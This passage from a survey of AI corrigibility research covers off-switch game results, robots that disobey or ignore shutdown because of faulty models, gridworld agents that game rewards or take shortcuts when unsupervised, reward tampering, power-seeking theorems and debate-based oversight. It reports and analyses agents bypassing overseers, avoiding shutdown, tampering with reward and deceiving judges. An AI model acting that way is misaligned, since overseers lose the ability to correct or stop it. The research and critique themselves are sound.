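The person's two kinds of mistake also affect the robot's choice differently. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that five numbers determine that choice, whatever the robot believes and however irrational the person is: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. If the person wrongly blocks good actions with probability b and wrongly allows bad ones with probability w, waiting in the running example is worth 8 − 8b − 4w. If the person approves everything (b = 0, w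 = 1), waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot never gains by bypassing them. If a more cautious person never allows a bad action but blocks 60 per cent of good ones (b = 0.6, w = 0), waiting is worth only 3.2, and the robot bypasses them.

The robot may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 6.8, and the robot can infer the right answer from old messages 95 per cent of the time. Reading them and then deciding alone is worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference, because a robot that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. This may be the most serious weakness for long-term control,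 since a capable system that runs for years will have learned a great deal.

### Robots with the wrong model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied repeated decisions. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would really prefer, based on all the orders so far. They proved that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person is not perfectly rational. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage. As it learns, it eventually follows an order only when the order is the best one.

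They then gave the robot a wrong model. In simulations with ten actions, the person cared about ten features of each action, but the robot knew about only some of them. It disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. It probably mistook orders based on the missing features for errors. If someone tells a delivery robot to take a longer route past a hospital because the short one is noisy, and the robot's model covers only time and fuel, no preference it can represent explains the order. Giving the robot irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a richer model.

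They also suggested a way for a robot to check its model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then calculates how often it would have obeyed if each had been the only order it ever received. If its model is right, a robot that estimates preferences in a particular way, without a prior, should obey nearly every first order. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

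*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this type of check would miss. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then does harm at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores the off switch forever.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the code. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest, and a safe action is worth 1 to everybody. One robot in ten has a plus where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the people it would hurt. The risky action then looks better under both of the possibilities the robot considers, so it takes that action whatever anyone orders. In 5 per cent of cases, a faulty robot serves someone the action hurts,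 which lowers the average outcome by 2.5 points. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so the average is below zero whatever strategy people use. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, since the faulty robot ignores that too.

Forcing the robot to obey the instruction helps, because people can then order the safe action, shut down any robot that does something else, and expect 0.9 points. But the faulty version will take a route on which nobody can press the button, if there is one. Carey tried compensating the robot for being shut down, as Armstrong had proposed, but the robot still avoids the button if it gains slightly more by doing so, as does Holtman's later agent.

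Carey grants that the off-switch theorems hold if the designers make no mistakes in the prior or the reward function. But an off switch is meant for cases where they have made one. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as the sign error, and that these failures parallel objections Soares and colleagues raised in 2015.

### When the agent knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows and more, but an agent more capable than its overseer would have information the overseer lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person perfectly rational and lets each side see only part of the situation. It proves that the agent can always wait without loss if the person knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows.

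Garber and colleagues constructed a case in which telling the person more makes the agent defer less. A person wants to delete some files, and an agent has code for the job. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the agent knows which. The computer runs one of three equally likely operating systems. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
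|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the person can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. In the best plan, the agent always waits and the person allows the code only on version 2.0. This plan is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the person can now see the full version number and the agent still always waits, the person allows the code on 1.1 and 2.0, and the plan is worth (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.17. But the agent can do better by running type A code at once and waiting only when it has type B. The person can then infer from the wait that the code is type B, so they block it on 1.0, where it would crash the machine, and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. This plan is worth (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33. With more information, the person gets a better result on average and makes fewer of the decisions.

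If the agent could tell the person the type of code, the person could make every decision and the pair would get 1.67, the maximum possible. Garber and colleagues proved that an agent that can pass on everything it sees can always wait. When an agent can send only a few different messages, allowing one more can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The more an agent's knowledge exceeds what people can take in, the less they can rely on the first result, because it requires the agent to pass on everything it sees.

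They also considered a person who ignores what the agent's waiting reveals, which is probably more realistic. Extra information can leave such a person worse off, so an agent might have a reason to withhold it. In all these games the agent still maximises the person's payoff, so it is fair to ask why anyone should mind. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, presumably including keeping control of the decision.

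### Misleading answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the agent would value asking at all. The proof that waiting is never worse resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent would allow for some chance of error. Designers might well want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent can also prefer not to receive information, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

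Even an agent that values information may not defer. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, wonders whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice would refuse a booking with negative value. But Alice may mislead Rob, for instance by deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob books without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent.

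If e were 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, as long as Rob didn't have to act on it. If she refused, Rob would calculate that the booking was still worth about 2.8 to her on average, and would go ahead. An agent can therefore have reason to listen to people without having reason to obey them. The original game could not show this difference, because the person in it never gave a wrong answer.

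### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the newest of these models, an AI agent is meant to learn the habit of asking. At each step, the agent chooses between "play", which means acting on its own, and "ask". At the same time, the person chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so nobody can stop the agent if it plays. Overman and Bayati made this rule to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

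They prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the person does not lose. The first is that the game has a "potential", a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value when only that player changes strategy. The person's value then equals the potential plus a term that depends only on what the agent does. The second condition is that this term does not fall when the agent asks less often. When the agent gains by playing, the potential rises and the term does not fall, so the person's value cannot fall.

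The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but then the theorem is close to trivial, because the two values are equal. Overman and Bayati also give a version for rewards that nearly match. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so small differences can add up to a large loss over a long run.

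They tested the idea by training an agent to cross a grid of 10 by 12 squares, then putting lava in three places along its route. The person overseeing it could recognise lava but did not know the way, and could only replace the agent's move with a random safe one. Both players learned by trial and error, losing 50 points when the agent entered lava and 0.1 each time the agent asked or the person oversaw. The rate of violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about half the time to 28 per cent.

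In a more realistic test, language models handled 144 office and household tasks with gaps in the instructions, such as placing a trade without knowing the amount. Overman and Bayati report fewer safety violations, but a second language model stood in for the person. In both tests the designers had told the players which actions were unsafe or how much harm they would do, so the agent learned when to ask from penalties that someone had already set correctly.

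### Who supplies the prior?

Defenders of this approach have a good answer to many of these results. If the robot has an accurate prior and an accurate model of how people err, it bypasses someone only when that is better for them on average, as with the toddler. In Carey's examples, the model is wrong, and designers can work on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience until their models are better.

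The reply depends heavily on the robot's prior. Suppose that an action worth 10 or −20 has an even chance of being good, and that the person errs 10 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.5 and acting is worth −5, so a robot with the right prior waits. A robot that is wrongly 99 per cent sure the action is good will wait only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. It therefore bypasses the person, who could have corrected its error, and leaves them 8.5 points worse off on average than if it had waited.

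Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who gets the prior from market research. That could work for coffee or hotel rooms, but nobody has comparable data on the choices for which control matters most, such as whether to adopt Russell's example of a plan that halts climate change and permanently turns the sky orange. Neth argues that the right prior is presumably as hard to write down as the right reward function, which the game was supposed to spare designers from writing.

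This may overstate the difficulty, because a prior can be useful without being exact. It could be very broad, and the result about extra features suggests that a broad prior favours obedience. However, Carey points out that reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

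Designers could instead have the robot assume that people never err, so that it would wait no matter how confident it was. But it would then also obey the toddler. Neth objects that many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology, so people are unlikely to deploy a system without one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must have some uncertainty to defer to an imperfectly rational person, and leaves open whether designers could build priors that favour deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats uncertainty as only one of three requirements, along with preferences that leave some options unranked and goals that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

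Carey's own suggestion requires designers to get much less right. A small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, would override the robot's choices even if the robot's prior, reward function and list of actions were all faulty. The robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove or bypass it. Carey thought a cooperative game could describe such a system but did not construct one. Some later designs force the agent to wait, whatever it believes about the person.

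## From 2017: gridworld tests and theorems about power-seeking

Designers specify Carey's shutdown module, Armstrong's correction term and Holtman's penalties by hand, but developers usually reward an agent for good results and let training determine what it pursues. From 2017, some researchers trained agents in very small worlds to see what they would learn. Others proved theorems about how many goals would lead an agent to avoid being switched off.

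### Nine small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine test worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. In every world the agent sees its reward, but not the score the researchers use to measure what they actually want. In five worlds the reward differs from this hidden score because it leaves something out. In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty is to earn the reward despite some hazard.

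In the off-switch world, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal beyond a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables that square. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour via the button as 12, so they earn 42 and 38 points if nothing stops the agent. But a stopped agent ends with −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, and an agent that maximises reward presses the button. The hidden score counts only the episodes in which nothing stops the agent, so the direct route scores 4 points higher.

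Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms. A2C, which adjusts its behaviour directly in response to results, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's proof predicts. To get this result, they had to change the code slightly so that Rainbow learned from the move the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had chosen.

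The same property harmed Rainbow in another gridworld, where gold is worth 50 points and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. After drinking, the agent moves at random most of the time. Rainbow drinks because it estimates the value of each position as if it will act perfectly from there on. When it used Sarsa's learning rule instead of its own, it walked around the flask. A learning rule that makes an agent ignore interruptions can therefore also make it ignore damage to itself.

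In the other worlds with an incomplete reward, both algorithms earned high rewards by doing the wrong thing.

| World | What the agent's reward depends on | What both algorithms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | How many tomatoes look watered | To stand with a bucket over the head, which makes every tomato look watered |
| Boat race | Entering arrow squares in the right direction | To step back and forth over one arrow |
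| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal, with a 30-point fine for a shortcut if the supervisor is there | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
| Box pushing | Reaching a goal quickly | To push a box where the agent cannot retrieve it |

Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent by a score hidden from it, which may seem unfair, on the grounds that real designers also leave things out of their rewards and want agents to follow the spirit of an instruction. They did not expect either algorithm to pass, since neither has any mechanism for doing so. The failures show that agents trained by ordinary reward maximisation easily find such loopholes. A pass would show less because, as they point out, a test suite can reveal problems but not prove there are none.

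Later researchers used the suite mainly as a benchmark. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it beside Safety Gym, whose simulated robots have to avoid unsafe areas. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) uses a world from the suite where the agent must keep out of the water around an island. Both of the 2017 algorithms had learned to cross that island only after entering the water more than 100 times. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reuses five of the worlds and adds versions written as office tasks, such as migrating a database. The instructions never mention safety, so the agent must learn from experience what is dangerous. Other researchers have since trained agents in gridworlds to be neutral about how long they run.

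### A correct reward and an unintended goal

One of the nine worlds tests what happens when the surroundings change. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the researchers then move the bridge by one square. After the move, the agents failed through simple incompetence. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, in some cases because they ran straight at the lava.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran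 to the end.

The agent now scored poorly on a reward that had been correct throughout, whereas the boat-race agent scored well on a reward that was wrong. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour, so the agent's success could not show which it had learned.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the agent's "critic", a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. Its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would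 have predicted the wrong behaviour.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. A third agent earned its reward by opening chests, which used up keys. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it learned to pursue keys even when they no longer helped it earn reward. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

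More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, however, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without any reward information.

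To vary the training, developers have to know what to vary. This is obvious with a coin, but less so with an agent that always stopped on command in training. It may have learned to stop on command, to stop when someone is watching, or to stop when it has little left to do. Developers can separate some of these possibilities by changing the conditions, but it would be much harder to train an agent on real opportunities to escape their control.

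### Tampering with the reward

The agent under the bucket interfered with the information that determined its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of interference into a formal problem. In their model a program calculates the agent's reward, and the settings of that program are part of the world. At time t the agent receives

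R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t stands for the program's current settings. The designers intended R(S_t; Θ*), with the correct settings Θ*. The agent's actions can affect both the state and the later settings. It has an instrumental goal to tamper if it is able to change the settings and the change would increase the reward it receives.

In one example gridworld, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants each diamond to earn +1 and each rock −1, but the program mistakenly starts by rewarding rocks and not diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward settings. The agent can also step on the settings, which switches them between −1 and +1. An optimal agent's behaviour depends on exactly what it maximises.

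| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| Reward by its present settings, allowing for how later settings would change its behaviour | Avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present settings, planning as if they would always guide its behaviour | Does not avoid the user or tamper, and collects diamonds once corrected |
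| Reward by the user's true wishes, which it has to learn | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row protects its goal for the reason Omohundro gave in 2008. The agent in the third row plans the same way as Holtman's 2020 agent, and this way of planning causes the bureaucratic blindness of Holtman's agent. The agent in the fourth row is the kind Russell's group studied. Another design avoids tampering by having the agent estimate what the settings would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless plan. The agent then maximises reward according to those settings.

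Everitt and colleagues state what these results assume. The result for the third agent assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later settings. Either assumption could fail. For example, if other people can read an agent's settings, the agent may gain by changing them to look cooperative. The result for the second agent also assumes that the settings reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter them to learn from the user's reaction.

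An agent that leaves the settings alone may still put a bucket over its head. One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done. If some fixed plan reliably does the job, such a reward can be designed to favor only that plan, but then the designers could have programmed the plan directly. The other remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, since an agent that put on the bucket itself could still work out that the tomatoes were drying. For this to work, the reward program must interpret those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward.

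Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, are more pessimistic. Their agent must learn its goal from its rewards. A cleaning robot that receives a 1 whenever its owner finds the room tidy might conclude that the goal is a tidy room, or that the goal is for the 1 to arrive. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. It could try to tell them apart by sending itself a 1 while the room is dirty, but the 1 would then arrive, so nothing it observed could refute the second explanation. The robot therefore has a reason to take over the channel that delivers its reward.

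The argument needs further assumptions about what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises one as the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less able opponent if winning is possible. This matters because people would presumably try to defend the channel. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this type. Their paper also discusses ways of avoiding the problem, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead or imitate people, and the main concerns about each.

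Both analyses of tampering are about agents that pursue reward, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that training may not produce such agents. An agent that runs past the coin to reach the end of the level has no reason to tamper with a program that counts coins. But reward is perfectly correlated with success throughout training, so an agent might learn to pursue reward itself. Researchers have more recently tested whether language models do this.

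### Counting reward functions

Designers who cannot be sure which goal an agent will learn can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal answer.

Suppose the coffee robot must choose to be off, on in the kitchen, or on in the office, and then stay in that state forever. Its reward function gives the three states the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

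| Off | Kitchen | Office | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Office |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Office |

Four of the six reward functions favour staying on because two of the robot's three possible destinations require it, not because being on is itself rewarded. With 99 rooms to choose from, 99 per cent of the reward functions would favour staying on.

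The general theorem also considers every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among states. An agent "tends" to choose one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. Turner and colleagues proved that an agent which maximises its average reward over an endless future tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. A robot that is off has only one long-run outcome, so such agents tend to avoid shutdown whenever other outcomes are available.

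In these theorems, power is the average value an agent could achieve across many reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 1/2 on average. Having a choice of two rooms is worth 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. But the action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which that action is best with probability 1/3 and the alternative with probability 2/3, because gaining the power requires a detour.

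The proof about shutdown applies equally to any other single state where a robot could stay forever. For example, a robot of this kind also tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. Shutdown differs only in that the robot cannot leave it.

The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller treated being off in the kitchen, office, hall and cupboard as separate states, each with its own reward, four of the six resting places would be shutdowns, and switching off would be best under two thirds of the orders. The exact proportion means little, but the original conclusion is usually right, because in most realistic models a running agent can reach far more states than a stopped one.

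The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe in full. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to extend further, but acknowledged that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others, which is the question that matters most for human control.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Trained agents are seldom perfect, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that agents can tend to seek power without being perfect. The tendency depends on whether rearranging the inputs to a decision procedure redirects its choice. If every input that leads the agent to shut down has n rearrangements that lead it to stay on, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then at least n times as many inputs lead it to stay on as to shut down. In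 the table above, n is 2.

Even a procedure that picks a destination at random meets the condition. A robot that follows this procedure stays on two times in three without wanting anything, so "seek" in the title is a strong word. A procedure that always chooses shutdown fails the condition.

The paper illustrates retargeting with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for objects in other rooms could make it leave. A better explorer will leave if the reward for a sword elsewhere is higher than the reward for a key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect, and to produce more power-seeking as a result. In 2022 they thought training was safe because agents could not learn the complicated sequences of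 actions needed to resist shutdown. That reason is now much weaker, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

Neither paper accounts for the fact that training rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. For the CoinRun agent, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The paper then puts the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and cannot reach any state it saw in training.

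The main step of the proof swaps two rewards. Suppose the robot can shut down, which earns a reward once, or it can keep returning to a charging dock. All other states are worth nothing, and each reward counts for 0.9 of one received a step earlier. If the robot visits the dock every other step, its visits are worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

times the reward for one immediate visit. A goal that gives 10 for being off and 1 for the dock makes shutdown worth 10 and staying on worth about 5.3, so the robot shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth about 53, so the robot stays on. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the swapped goal as fitting the training equally well.

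Swapping rewards does not always turn a goal that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. With 10 for being off and 4 for the dock, the robot stays on, and swapping the two rewards does not change that. So although every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on, some goals that favour staying on have no partner that favours shutdown.

The dock is a recurrent state, meaning the agent can be sure of returning to it. If there are n such states, and the agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to be worth more than a single visit, each goal that favours shutdown is paired with n different goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is 9. To turn this proportion into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it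 at random from those that fit. They list both assumptions as simplifications for future work to relax.

### Are the goals equally likely?

Thorstad objects to the second assumption. He imagines a person who sees an albino snake for the first time and finds it unattended. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. A decent person walks away, and adding more bad options hardly changes the odds, because experience with other animals and other people's property carries over. If every goal that fits past experience were equally likely, that experience would not carry over. The chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each option added.

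Thorstad argues that present AI models are more like the person. They learn general features such as theft and danger, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour one in unfamiliar circumstances. He concludes that the theorem is not significant new evidence that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down.

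He is right that equal likelihood is implausible, and Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some rearrangements are likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. The experiments of Langosco and colleagues also support him. In one, an agent preferred colour to shape 89 per cent of the time, which an agent choosing at random would not have done. But the experiments are not very reassuring, because the CoinRun agent's bias led it away from the goal its designers intended. Language models have learned from far more varied material than a few kinds of video-game level, which probably makes their generalisations closer to what people would expect. Experiments are needed to determine how close they are when a request to stop conflicts with a task.

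Part of the theorem still holds if the possible goals are not equally likely. Every goal that fits the training and favours shutdown has at least one counterpart that fits equally well and favours staying on. Good behaviour in training therefore cannot by itself prove that an agent will shut down in a situation that is new in every relevant respect.

A weaker assumption also gives a weaker bound. Suppose training is at most k times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as it is to produce any one of that goal's n partners. The same counting argument then shows that the probability of shutdown is at most

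k/(k + n).

With nine recurrent states, the limit is 10 per cent when k is 1 (equal likelihood), 50 per cent when k is 9 and 99 per cent when k is 891. The theorem does not give a value for k, which depends on what the agent has learned and how it generalises. If experience carries over as well as Thorstad expects, k could be enormous and the bound would be almost uninformative.

Developers may be able to raise k. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few requests to shut down, and thinks adding more could improve safety. The CoinRun result is mildly encouraging, since changing 2 per cent of the levels made a large difference. Once training includes shutdown, the proof also no longer applies as it stands, because it requires the shutdown state to be new.

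Two other arguments for expecting power-seeking do not depend on counting the goals that fit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but finds that this claim often predicts little, because in many situations no option gives clearly more power than the others. According to the paper, the claim should predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The situations where people would most need to keep control are probably of this kind.

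*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen bad goals. An agent planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would earn high rewards by behaving well, and training would reinforce the bad goal behind that behaviour. This explains how a bad goal might survive training, but it assumes the agent already has one and can tell when its supervisors would penalise it.

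## From 2018: judging a stronger system through debate

Scalable oversight research looks for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise work it could not do or check unaided, so that training does not reward work that only looks good. Some researchers test such methods by "sandwiching", in which non-experts try to match experts' performance with an AI model's help. Others train strong systems on a weaker system's labels. In debate, two strong systems argue and the overseer decides which one is right.

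### A judge who checks one number

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a debate in which two equally capable systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and neither system has to lie because both may give the same answer. Debate was meant to improve the judgements used in training. Irving and colleagues expected developers to need other methods for systems that behave differently in new conditions, as the CoinRun agent did.

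One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, one system, the claimant, says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually six. The judge can add but has time to test only one number. The claimant must give a count for each half of the range, and the other system, the challenger, picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left.

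| Range in dispute | Claimant's counts | True counts | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against the claimant. The two counts must add up to the disputed total, so a false total always leaves a false count in at least one half. An honest claimant would have survived every challenge. The judge tests just one number however large the range is, and doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers and 100 for about 10³⁰.

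Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly, so in the prime example the challenger must know the true count for every range. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy, and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with human judges.

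The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six bright pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly, and with four, 48.2 per cent. In the debates, two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing bright pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The honest side won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. When the liar could change its story partway through, those figures fell to 74.4 and 59.7 per cent. Many of the successful lies passed a 5 off as an 8, probably because the honest side could not reveal the dark gaps that an 8 would have filled. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, whereas a debater using language can state something false.

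### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, they countered ambiguous statements by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

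Suppose two systems debate whether a new drug is safe at a certain dose. Both have learned from thousands of similar drugs that it is unsafe. The claimant argues that it is safe, using a calculation of how the body processes the drug in 1,024 small steps, one of which is wrong. If the challenger does not know which, it has to guess correctly ten times in a row which half of the remaining steps contains the error, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 99 per cent chance of missing the error. The challenger can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound calculation.

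A claimant can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the claimant repeatedly picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true, yet each sounds plausible.

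Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. If each of 30 claims is 99 per cent likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all are true is 74 per cent. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

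### Writing out every step, or estimating where the error is

The original theorem could require the honest side to carry out exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a liar that uses exponentially many. The claimant writes out the whole argument, so the challenger can search all 1,024 steps of the drug calculation and take the bad one to the judge. But the claimant has to spell out everything in steps a person could judge, which may make the argument far longer than the reasoning the AI used to reach its answer. For a large change to a program, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

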